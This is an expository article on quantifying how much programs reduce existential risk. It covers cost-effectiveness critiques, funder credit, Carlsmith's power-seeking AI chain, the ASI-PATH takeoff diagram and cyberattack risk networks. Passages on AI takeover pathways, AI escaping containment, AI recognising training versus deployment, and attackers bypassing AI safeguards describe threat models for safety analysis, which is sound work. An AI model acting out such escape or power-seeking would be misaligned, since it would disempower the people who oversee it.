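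Thorstad first adds the other dangers that could end humanity, for a total risk of 20% a century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. (One percent of the biological risk is at most 0.0007% of this total, so the size of a 1% reduction depends on which risk it refers to.) He then assumes that the intervention lowers risk only in the present century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. He makes the second change because he doubts that people today can do much about the risk a million years from now, though they may be able to lower it in their own century and perhaps the next few.

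Thorstad makes a related objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom multiplies this probability by the number of people who could live over the next billion years. If the risk per century is constant, it would have to fall to about two in a million for humanity to have a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century, so Thorstad argues that Bostrom's "small" reduction is actually enormous.

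In the comments on a forum post about Thorstad's paper, Ord agreed that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of reducing risk in this one, and said he had made broadly the same point in his book *The Precipice*. But he argued that the program only has to get humanity through the present danger, as long as there is some chance that the risk then becomes very low for other reasons. He pointed to the nautilus, a group of sea animals that has survived for about 500 million years. A 1-in-400 chance that humanity lasts that long would by itself contribute an expected 1.25 million years, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

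A small change to Ord's model shows that the value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 99% chance that it stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century from the next century on. A 10% relative cut this century, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 2.1 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

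*High risk, low reward* discusses a more confident version of the same idea, the time of perils hypothesis, in which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, a 10% cut this century is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the other 49. Thorstad offers the analogy that someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while someone who faces the same chance every day for a year might do better to enjoy the time left.

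The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether risk will fall. Sittler describes two possibilities. If a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, account for most of the danger, then a humanity that survives for a long time has probably dealt with them, so the risk would fall. If instead people keep inventing new technologies and each could be disastrous, the risk could stay high indefinitely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity passes through the danger from superintelligent AI only once, unlike the dangers from repeated asteroid strikes or an endless series of inventions. If so, a model that assumes a constant hazard overstates the long-run risk from AI. Thorstad does not address whether AI itself could end the dangerous period, which he considers too large a question for his paper.

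*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that preventing extinction remains enormously valuable even under pessimistic guesses. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, the value falls by a factor of 100, which is small compared with estimates that allow for 10⁵² future people. A commenter objected that this changes the case for funding extinction prevention, because donors would have to accept that some technology could remove nearly all other risks and that a small chance of a vast population should guide their spending.

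Someone who counts only the people alive today can avoid most of this argument, but still has to say which risk the program cuts and for how many years.

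## Probability of success times counterfactual impact

A relative risk reduction of 20% can describe a program that reliably removes a fifth of the danger. It can also describe a long shot that usually achieves nothing and occasionally removes most of it. The third encoding separates the chance of success from what success would achieve:

expected cut = P × s × c

P is the probability that the program has an effect. The size s is the cut in risk if it does, compared with a world in which nobody does the work. The share c is the fraction of that cut that would not have happened without the program. In the three-step example, P is 25%, s is 8 points and c is 1, so the expected cut is 2 points.

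Setting c to 1 means that nobody else would have made the discovery. Suppose instead that another group would make it in half of the cases where the program succeeds, and in no others. Then c is 0.5 and the expected cut is 1 point. The other group's work alone lowers the baseline risk from 10% to 9%, and the program then lowers it to 8%. A modeler who sets c to 0.5 but leaves the baseline at 10% gets a risk of 9% with the program instead of 8%.

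Often the other group would have made the discovery later. If it would have done so a year later, and the danger is spread evenly over the 25 years, the program prevents only one year's share of the 8 points, or about 0.3 points.

This encoding still uses one of the first two, because s has to be written as either percentage points or a share of the baseline. That choice determines how the expected cut changes with the baseline.

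### What counts as success

P and s have to refer to the same event. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a reliable test for misaligned AI, and laboratories then have a 50% chance of adopting it. Adoption would cut the risk by 8 percentage points. If success means finding the test, P is 50% and s is 4 points, because the test has only a 50% chance of being adopted. If success means adoption, P is 25% and s is 8 points. The expected reduction is 2 points under either definition. But if the researchers estimate P as the chance of finding the test, and a policy expert estimates s assuming every laboratory uses it, the result is 4 points, twice the correct figure.

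"No effect" also needs a definition. Nearly any program changes the risk slightly, so an effect of exactly zero is very unlikely. In practice, modelers use "no effect" to mean an effect too small to matter, and P depends on the threshold they choose.

A program can also make things worse. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities allowed for this in twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, that might change existential risk over the next 120 to 180 years. Four numbers describe each project:

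- the probability that it has any effect
- the probability that the effect is good, given that there is one
- the size of a bad effect relative to a good one, m
- the basis points of risk that a good effect removes per billion dollars, g

The expected cut per billion dollars is then:

P(effect) × g × [P(good) − P(bad) × m]

Duffy defines the first number as the chance of a "non-zero counterfactual impact", so it already accounts for the possibility that someone else would have done the work. Multiplying the result by a separate factor for replaceability counts that possibility twice.

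| Scenario | P(effect) | P(good), given an effect | m | g | Expected basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 1.5 |

The midpoints of the ranges for scenario 4 give 2.1 basis points instead of 1.6. The published figure comes out if each range is the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which most values are low and a few are much higher. The average of g is then 2.02 and the average of m is 0.284:

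0.9 × 2.02 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.284) = 1.58

The same method gives 0.15 for scenario 1. These figures are in basis points per billion dollars, so the $100 million project in scenario 4 removes an expected 0.16 basis points.

Scenarios 1 and 4 assume the same gain from success and the same 9% chance of doing harm (0.2 × 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.1). But the chance of doing good is 11% in scenario 1 and 81% in scenario 4, which is the main reason the expected cut is almost eleven times as large in scenario 4. The gap is large enough to change a grant decision. Duffy finds that, counting only the next few generations, $1,000 buys the equivalent of 188 years of healthy life in scenario 4 and 13 in scenario 1. The same money buys 19 years if it goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

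In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about these results, Clatterbuck (2024) concludes that projects with a very large g can withstand a low chance of success and a fair chance of backfiring, but that these chances are extremely important for more realistic projects. Halving P(effect) halves the expected cut in risk whatever g is, so a large g helps only by leaving a margin over the alternative use of the money. Scenario 9 has the same low probabilities as scenario 1, but it removes 50 to 150 basis points of risk per billion dollars if it goes well, and is about 40 times as cost-effective as bed nets.

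No value of g can make a project beneficial if its harms outweigh its benefits on average. With a 55% chance that an effect is good, a project breaks even when a bad effect is 1.22 times as large as a good one. If m were 1.5 in scenario 1, the project would raise the risk on average, and a larger g would raise it further. Duffy limits the harm to a fraction of the benefit, and lists this among the assumptions that favor existential risk work. Another such assumption is the probability that a $100 million project has any effect, which Duffy considers "pretty high" even in the cautious scenarios. The rates also assume no diminishing returns, so they don't show that ten such projects would achieve ten times as much as one.

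### Success as an event or as a discount

A modeler who thinks a project has a 30% chance of failing can reduce its estimated value by 30%. Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model, a tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, instead simulates the project many times, 150,000 by default. In each simulation, it randomly determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, and records the full value, zero or a loss, respectively.

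For existential risk, a successful project cuts the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades. The simulation then determines whether a catastrophe happens. The project gets no credit in runs where humanity would have survived those decades anyway or where the catastrophe happens despite the project.

The two methods give the same average but different spreads. If a project is worth v when it succeeds and nothing otherwise, its average value over many simulations is P × v, the same as the discount gives. The table shows three ways to simulate the program with a 25% chance of an 8-point cut. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average.

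| What the simulation decides at random | Result of a single run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 2-point cut every time | 2 points | 0 |
| Whether the program succeeds | An 8-point cut in 25% of runs, nothing in the rest | 2 points | 3.5 points |
| Whether it succeeds and whether catastrophe follows | One catastrophe prevented in 2% of runs, no difference in the rest | 2 points | 14 points |

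The third method needs very many runs when the cut is small. With Duffy's scenario 4 project, 150,000 runs would contain about 2.5 prevented catastrophes on average, and about one batch in 12 would contain none. With scenario 1, most batches would contain neither a prevented catastrophe nor a caused one, and about one in 13 would show the project doing net harm, although its true average effect is good. Rethink Priorities had this problem on a larger scale. When it allowed for a long future, its estimates for existential risk projects swung between positive and negative from one batch to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

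One commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement asked why the team used simulation, since the result is roughly a product of several uncertain quantities and could be calculated directly. The team replied that simulation is slower and noisier but lets them build more kinds of model. The objection is reasonable for someone who cares only about the average, because multiplication gives the average exactly and the spread from simulation is only noise around it.

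The spread of outcomes matters to a funder who dislikes wasting money or doing harm. Scenarios 4 and 5 have nearly the same average, but the chance of raising the risk is 9% in scenario 4 and about 40% in scenario 5. When Duffy scored both for a funder slightly averse to having no effect or a negative one, scenario 4 fell from 188 to about 2 per $1,000, and scenario 5 fell from 200 to about −60. Bed nets stayed at about 20, ahead of both.

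Those scores count only catastrophes that the project prevents or causes, as in the third row of the table. Duffy also scored the projects by how much they change the probability of catastrophe, as in the second row. With a mild penalty for bad or uncertain results, both scenarios then scored above 100, well ahead of bed nets. The choice of what to simulate can determine whether a cautious funder makes the grant, even though the expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe is the same throughout.

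Rethink Priorities released a new cross-cause model in 2026 to guide a fund that divides donations among causes. According to its *Methodology*, the model simulates a range of results for each recipient and then weighs them according to different attitudes to risk. One attitude described in *How the Donor Compass model works* gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, very little to those above the 99th, and none to those above the 99.9th. This lowers an AI safety fund's score from about 1.1 × 10³⁰ to −27 × 10³⁰. If both scores summarize the same simulated results, the expected harms must be over 95% as large as the expected gains. The fund's positive average is then a small difference between two much larger numbers, and a slight increase in the chance of backfiring could make it negative.

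The new model still uses a simple discount in one place, cutting the value of work outside AI safety by 40% to allow for the possibility that AI transforms the world and makes that work less useful. A team member said in the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch post that the 40% came from informal conversations with several people, and that refining it would probably matter less than distinguishing a lower chance that the work has any effect from a smaller effect.

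### Would someone else have done it?

The share c is often called replaceability when the intervention is a person taking a job. A 2026 calculator for people considering careers in AI safety multiplies the whole field's reduction of the risk by one person's share of the field's research, and then by c, the chance that nobody equally good would have filled the position. The default for c is 30%, which is a guess, and the calculator's author doubted that anyone could measure it. The author has since conceded that some of the calculator's inputs were wrong, so only its structure is useful here.

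A counterfactual impact of 30% for taking a safety job can mean that the job would otherwise have stayed empty in three cases out of ten, or that the next candidate would do 70% as much good in it. Neither reading accounts for what the next candidate does if someone else takes the job. If they take another safety job that would have stayed empty, the first person's decision indirectly fills that job too, so 30% is too low. The figure is too high if they join an AI laboratory and speed up the development of dangerous AI.

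Dividing a field's effect by its headcount causes a separate error. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* assumes the research community has a 10% chance of averting disaster in the cases where its work matters, and divides this by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this measures the average researcher's contribution, while someone choosing a career needs to know what one more researcher would add. The commenter thought 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. If so, one more researcher would add less than the average researcher does, even if nobody else would have taken their place.

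Funders can replace each other as well. Rethink Priorities notes in its 2026 methodology that a grant may draw new donors to a project or lead existing ones to give elsewhere. It expects less of this displacement in small fields, where other donors are less likely to step in. Its model omits both effects because there is little data on what other donors would otherwise have done.

### Counting research years instead of risk

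The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compares programs by their benefit in quality-adjusted research years, without estimating s. A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic is more relevant to safety, and the center converts students' work into the equivalent amount of work by a research scientist. A program's benefit is the expected number of these years with it, minus the expected number without it. This accounts for replaceability, because research that would have happened anyway is included in both numbers and cancels out.

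The Center acknowledges that measuring programs' effects in basis points of existential risk would make them easier to compare with other kinds of work. It doesn't use this measure because the conversion would require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Evidence on how many researchers a program attracts and what they go on to study is easier to find and is available sooner.

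The Center estimates that a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, produced 360 adjusted years for $110,000, or about 3,300 per million dollars. A university student group produced 50 for $350,000, or about 140 per million. If every adjusted year lowers the risk by the same amount, the workshop is about 23 times as cost-effective, whatever that amount is. A funder choosing between two research programs can therefore compare them without estimating that amount.

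The missing conversion matters when one of the options isn't research. Suppose a lobbying campaign removes one basis point for $10 million. The same money would buy about 33,000 adjusted years through workshops, so workshops are better only if each year removes more than 1/33,000 of a basis point. The Center's unit can't be used to check whether it does, and work by politicians or lobbyists has zero value in that unit. The Center suggests users could set a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goods. That would keep their decisions consistent, but someone would still have to estimate the rate.

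The adjustments also contain strong judgments. The Center treats research as losing 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later work can use more advanced AI, would value a year of research now at only 0.23 of a year done then.

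### When two funders are both necessary

Suppose a $300 million program would lower the risk by 2 basis points. Two funders would each pay half, and the program can't go ahead without both. Each funder can therefore correctly say that its counterfactual impact is 2 basis points, but the two claims add up to 4. With ten necessary funders, the claims would add up to ten times the real effect.

Funders can make bad grants when each counts the same reduction in risk as its own. Suppose two funders are each willing to pay up to $100 million per basis point. Each expects its $150 million to cut risk by 2 basis points, at $75 million per basis point, and agrees to pay. Together they spend $300 million on the same 2 basis points, or $150 million per basis point, which is above the limit they both set.

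The opposite error occurs when either funder would have paid the full cost alone. If one withdrew, the outcome would be the same, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the program reduces risk by 2 basis points.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide the effect into shares that add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join. If both funders are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 2 basis points. Each funder is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets a share of 1 basis point. At $150 million per basis point, both would then turn the program down, which is the right decision if neither has committed yet.

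But the Shapley value can lead to the wrong decision once one funder has committed. Suppose the first funder has paid its $150 million and cannot get it back. The second can now buy the full cut of 2 basis points for $150 million, which is within its limit, so it should pay. Its Shapley value is still 1 basis point, so by that measure it would refuse. Shapley values also don't distinguish a necessary funder from a redundant one. If either funder would have paid for everything alone, each still gets 1 basis point, although one of them could spend its money elsewhere without any loss.

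The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If a laboratory has to agree to use the research, it becomes a third necessary participant, and each funder's share falls to two thirds of a basis point. If instead one of the two funders splits into two foundations that are both necessary, their combined share rises from 1 to 1⅓ basis points without any change in what they do. More participants also require many more estimates. With ten, the modeler has to estimate what each of 1,024 combinations would achieve, although almost none of them will ever exist.

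Shapley values are better suited than counterfactual impact to dividing credit, or to planning by funders who decide together. A funder who knows what the others will do should use its own counterfactual impact, and shouldn't add it to the other funders' counterfactual impacts.

### Partial success

Multiplying one probability by one effect size treats every result as either a success or a failure, but real programs often end up in between. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of failing, a 25% chance of cutting the risk by 4 percentage points and a 25% chance of cutting it by 8. The expected cut is 3 points. A modeler who counts only the 8-point cut as success gets 2 points, while one who counts any improvement as success but assumes it is always worth 8 points gets 4.

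Using the average size of a success, 6 points, gives the right expected cut. But no success actually produces a 6-point cut, so the simplified model can mislead a funder who needs to know how likely the program is to reach some target. For a target of at least 5 points, the model gives a 50% chance, when the true chance is 25%.

The two-way split also doesn't specify what a larger budget would change. More money might raise the chance of success, increase the effect or make a backfire more likely. In the three-step example, doubling the chance of success from 25% to 50% doubles the expected cut in risk to 4 points. Doubling the effect instead is impossible, because it would mean cutting 16 points from a 10% risk. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its 2026 methodology that its new model lowers a project's overall effectiveness as funding grows, but doesn't distinguish a falling chance of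 success from a rising chance of harm.

The 2023 model had a related problem. A commenter noticed that its default settings gave a very large AI safety project a higher chance of failure than a small one. The commenter expected the large project to be less likely to have no effect, but more likely to succeed and more likely to backfire. A member of the team agreed with this reasoning.

If the commenter's pattern held in Duffy's scenario 1, and a larger budget raised the chance of any effect from 20% to 90% but changed nothing else, the expected cut in risk per billion dollars would rise from 0.15 to 0.67 basis points. A cautious funder would also have to consider the chance of making the risk worse, which would rise from 9% to about 40%.

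## Shifts in specific conditional probabilities

The third encoding requires someone to estimate how far a successful program would cut the risk of catastrophe, but it offers no method for doing so. The fourth encoding calculates the cut from a more local judgment. The modeler starts with a chain or network of events, decides which conditional probabilities the program changes, and gives them new values. The rest of the model turns those values into a new risk:

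p₀ = f(θ₁, …, θₖ, …, θₙ)

p₁ = f(θ₁, …, θₖ′, …, θₙ)

Each θ is one entry in the network, the probability of an event given a particular combination of earlier events. The function f combines the entries, and θₖ′ is the new value of the entry that the program changes. A program can also change several entries at once. In the three-step example, f is multiplication and the changed entry is the probability of misalignment. This calculation produces the percentage-point cut, which was an input in the first encoding.

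### Carlsmith's six-step chain

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
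4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's original estimates for the steps multiply to about 5%, although by 2022 Carlsmith put the overall risk above 10%.

As in the three-step chain, a 20% cut in any one step cuts the total by 20%. A program that cuts two steps by 20% each cuts the total by 36%, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64.

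By contrast, a cut of one percentage point removes more risk when it applies to a less likely step. In the three-step example, lowering the probability of misalignment from 0.40 to 0.39 removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, while lowering the probability of the first step from 0.50 to 0.49 removes only 0.20. Similarly, the same percentage-point improvement in a safeguard cuts risk by a larger proportion if the safeguard already works well. Raising its reliability from 95% to 97.5% halves its failure rate, and so halves the risk from any chain that requires it to fail. Raising its reliability from 50% to 52.5% cuts that risk by only 5%.

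Carlsmith warns that the total probability can depend too much on the number of steps in the chain, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step cannot reach a total above 53% with six steps or 28% with twelve. Cutting one step's probability by 20% then lowers the total by at most 10.6 percentage points with six steps and 5.6 with twelve. The relative reduction in the total is 20% in both cases, so for a long chain it is a safer measure than the percentage-point reduction.

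The choice of steps also determines how easily a modeler can represent a program. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to Carlsmith's, but includes the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. A modeler can represent a program that hides this from AI systems by lowering the probability of that claim. In Carlsmith's chain, the modeler has to work out which of the broader steps the program affects, and by how much.

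A later version of Carlsmith's chain runs in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. The user sets the probability of each of the six steps with a slider and can represent an intervention by moving one of them. This version also includes estimates from experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, whose totals differ widely, and it can replace each single probability with a range. As the ranges around Carlsmith's estimates widen, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. The expected benefit of a program depends on the mean, so research that cuts the probability of one step by a fifth removes about 1 percentage point of risk. A funder who used the median would wrongly estimate the reduction at 0.15 points.

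The Analytica version can also combine the chain's estimate with estimates from broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster. A user who then adjusts only the chain can easily understate an intervention's effect. Suppose the chain gives 10%, the broader arguments give 6%, and the user averages them to get 8%. Lowering one slider by a fifth reduces the chain's estimate to 8% and the average to 7%, a relative cut of only 12.5%. But both figures estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, so if the intervention prevents a fifth of cases, the user should lower both.

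### Separate pathways

Carlsmith treats the product of the six steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, because AI could cause one without every step being true. If it can happen in other ways, reducing the probability of one step by a given percentage reduces the total risk by a smaller percentage.

Suppose a 10% total risk consists of 6 percentage points from misaligned AI and 4 from deliberate misuse, and at most one of the two can happen. Halving the misalignment risk lowers the total to 7%, a relative cut of 30%. Even a perfect solution to misalignment would remove only 60% of the total. In general, if a pathway makes up a share s of the total risk and a program cuts that pathway by a share g, the total falls by a share g × s.

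The cut is smaller still when more than one pathway could lead to catastrophe in the same future. If two independent pathways each have a 60% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 84%. Halving the probability of one pathway lowers this to 72%, a relative cut of 14%. The program reduces total risk by less than the pathway's probability suggests because the other catastrophe still happens in many of the futures where the program prevents the first.

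The influence diagram by Barrett and Baum, which they call ASI-PATH, combines a chain with branching pathways. It describes an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, a process known as takeoff. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
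- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Several of these conditions then branch into alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain. Barrett and Baum attach their interventions to events on these lower branches:

| Intervention | Events it influences |
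|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | Creation of each type of self-improving AI; creation of a superintelligence without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Each way in which attempts to make the AI's goals safe can fail |
| Enhancing human abilities | Failure to limit a slow takeoff |
| Confinement built into the AI | Escape from containment |
| Enforcement by other AI systems | Escape from containment |

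The diagram has a separate arrow to each low-level event because an intervention may affect some events more than others. A review board might easily stop a large, dedicated project to imitate parts of the brain, but have little power over intelligence that emerges from the internet. Safety research alone has 30 arrows, one for each combination of three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each can fail, and failure before or during takeoff. The diagram has no probabilities, however, so it doesn't estimate how much each intervention reduces risk.

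Barrett and Baum are also unsure how some of the events combine. Safe goals might require measures both before and during takeoff, or either kind alone might be enough. They suggest that a modeler could assign a probability to each possibility. To see how much this matters, suppose that each kind of measure fails independently with probability 0.4, and that research halves the failure rate of the measures taken before takeoff.

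| What safety requires | Failure without research | Failure with research | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either measure | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Both measures | 0.64 | 0.52 | 19% |
| Unknown, with a 50% chance of each | 0.40 | 0.30 | 25% |

The cut in the last row is well below the average of the other two because most of the risk comes from the possibility that safety requires both measures, the case in which the research makes the smallest proportional difference.

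### Safeguards in models of cyberattacks

Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks have gone further in assigning numbers to networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The models break the probability of success into a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it.

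Each network starts from an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standardized set of test tasks. Experts, or language models standing in for them, estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The modelers then compare three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that solves the whole benchmark. This applies the fourth encoding to an increase in danger, since better AI changes entries in the network and the model calculates the effect on total damage.

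The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out any new defenses that companies might adopt in response. The paper suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. That factor should multiply only the damage that AI adds. Suppose one kind of attack causes $100 million of damage a year without AI and $150 million with it. A safeguard that keeps half of the attackers from using AI lowers the damage to $125 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by one half would give $75 million, which is less than the damage without AI.

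Some defenses can't be represented by lowering a single probability. Several of the models set the probability of successful reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, at 100%, because the attack would not start without it. They represent better reconnaissance as higher success at later steps. To represent a measure that hides information from attackers, a modeler would have to estimate how much it lowers success at each of those steps.

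*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method behind these networks. It distinguishes attackers who can try several techniques from attackers who must commit to one. When attackers must commit to one, their next-best technique limits how much a defense can reduce their success. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, and a defense halves the first rate to 30%. Attackers who know this will switch to the second technique, so their success rate falls only to 50%.

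Attackers can also respond to a defense in ways that the networks omit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people might attack if attacks succeeded more often. In their models, a defense that halves the success rate halves the damage. If a quarter of the attackers also gave up, the damage would fall by 62.5%. If the attackers instead tried twice as often, the damage would stay the same.

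In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose networks that include defenses as variables. In their phishing example, the effectiveness of detection methods can affect how much AI increases the volume of attacks. They want decision-makers to use such networks to find which defensive measure would reduce risk the most, and to see what follows if particular variables take hypothetical states.

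A modeler who uses a network this way must distinguish learning that a defense is in place from putting it there. Suppose companies with large security budgets tend to have both good phishing filters and well-trained staff. If the modeler enters that a company has a good filter, the network also raises the probability that its budget is large and its staff well trained, and the estimated risk falls for both reasons. If a government gives a filter to a company without one, the staff are no better trained than before. To calculate the effect of the gift, the modeler has to disconnect the filter from its usual causes in the network before changing it.

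### Easy and hard worlds

A modeler who changes one conditional probability in a chain to represent an intervention usually keeps the later ones fixed. But the later ones can change even if the intervention has no direct effect on those steps, because it changes which cases reach them.

Suppose nobody knows how hard it is to align advanced AI. There is a 50% chance that the world is easy, in which case the probability of misalignment is 0.2 and the probability that a misaligned AI takes over is also 0.2. There is a 50% chance that the world is hard, and both probabilities are 0.8. The total risk of takeover is:

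0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.02 + 0.32 = 34%

A modeler can describe the same risk with a two-step chain that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of world. The overall probability of misalignment is 0.5, and the probability of takeover given misalignment is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. Their product is the correct 34%.

Now suppose a research program halves the probability of misalignment in easy worlds, from 0.2 to 0.1, and achieves nothing in hard ones. The true risk becomes:

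0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.01 + 0.32 = 33%

In the chain, the overall probability of misalignment falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the modeler leaves the later step at 0.68, the result falls from 34% to 30.6% (0.45 × 0.68). The program then appears to cut the risk by 3.4 points, when the true cut is 1 point.

The error comes from a selection effect. Before the program, easy worlds account for 20% of the cases in which AI is misaligned. Afterwards they account for 11%, because the program has prevented half of the easy-world cases. A larger share of the remaining cases are in hard worlds, where takeover is more likely, so the probability of takeover given misalignment rises from 0.68 to 0.73 even though the program has not made any misaligned AI more dangerous.

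The error can also go the other way:

| Where research halves misalignment | True risk | Chain with the later step fixed at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy worlds only | 33% | 30.6% |
| Hard worlds only | 18% | 20.4% |
| Both | 17% | 17% |

The chain is exact in the last row because the program removes the same share of misalignment in easy and hard worlds, which leaves the mix of remaining cases unchanged. A modeler can keep the later step fixed when this condition holds, but many programs probably do not meet it. For instance, a technique that corrects simple mistakes in training may work well where alignment was going to be easy anyway and fail where it is hard.

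The error is large enough to affect funding. According to the chain, halving misalignment in hard worlds cuts the risk by 13.6 points, four times the 3.4-point cut from halving it in easy worlds. The true cuts are 16 points and 1 point. A funder who relied on the chain could choose a program for easy worlds because it cost a fifth as much as one for hard worlds, and get less risk reduction per dollar.

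### A node for alignment difficulty

The modeler can fix this by adding alignment difficulty to the network as a separate event, with arrows to both misalignment and takeover. This requires estimating five numbers instead of two: the probability that the world is easy, the probability of misalignment in each kind of world, and the probability of takeover given misalignment in each. The program changes only the probability of misalignment in easy worlds, and the network gives the correct 33%.

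Murray and colleagues describe the same technique for cyberattacks. When an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeler can add skill to the network as a common cause of those steps. Otherwise, the model will overstate the effect of a defense that mostly stops novices at the first step, because the attackers who get through are more skilled and succeed more often at later steps. Each of the nine cyber models covers a single level of attacker capability, which limits this problem but does not remove it, since attackers within a level also differ in skill.

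A common cause can distort the baseline as well as the effect of a program. In the example, the average probability of misalignment across the two kinds of world is 0.5, and so is the average probability that a misaligned AI would take over. Multiplying these averages gives 25%, which is 9 points too low. The missing amount is the covariance, which measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together:

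average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

0.34 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.09

The Analytica version of Carlsmith's chain treats uncertainty about each step as independent of uncertainty about the others. If alignment difficulty affects several steps, widening the ranges around them should raise the average risk, but the Analytica version will not show this increase.

Two kinds of world may also be too few. Some hard worlds are harder than others, so a program that works only in the easiest of them causes the same selection effect within the hard group. The modeler can keep splitting the groups until the estimated cut in risk hardly changes. With n steps and d levels of difficulty, the network requires n × d + d − 1 probabilities, so applying three levels to all six of Carlsmith's steps would require 20.

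### The benefits and costs of detail

The main benefit of the fourth encoding is that it shows how a program is supposed to work. The claim that research lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.32 is narrower than the claim that it lowers extinction risk by 2 percentage points, and alignment researchers are better placed to judge the narrower claim. A critic who argues for a lower baseline risk also has to say which probability is wrong, which helps show whether the objection applies to the program's effect too.

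Reviewers can check individual entries too. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasons given for them, and sending the model to an expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with records of past attacks. An expert would have less evidence for judging whether a probability of AI takeover was false.

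Strange results are also easier to explain when a model estimates each factor separately instead of only the total damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the model of state espionage gave a lower expected damage with 2025 AI than with no AI. The modelers found that all four main factors had fallen, and traced this partly to the language models they had used in place of experts. These language models predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

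The main drawback is the number of estimates required. One of the cyber models, for ransomware attacks on small companies, has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. Murray and colleagues say that a model of this kind can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Only the ransomware model used human experts to estimate the effect of AI, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight. An event with k direct causes, each of which either happens or does not, needs up to 2ᵏ estimates, so each added cause can double the number. Jackson and colleagues note that people also have to review the events and arrows regularly, as well as the numbers.

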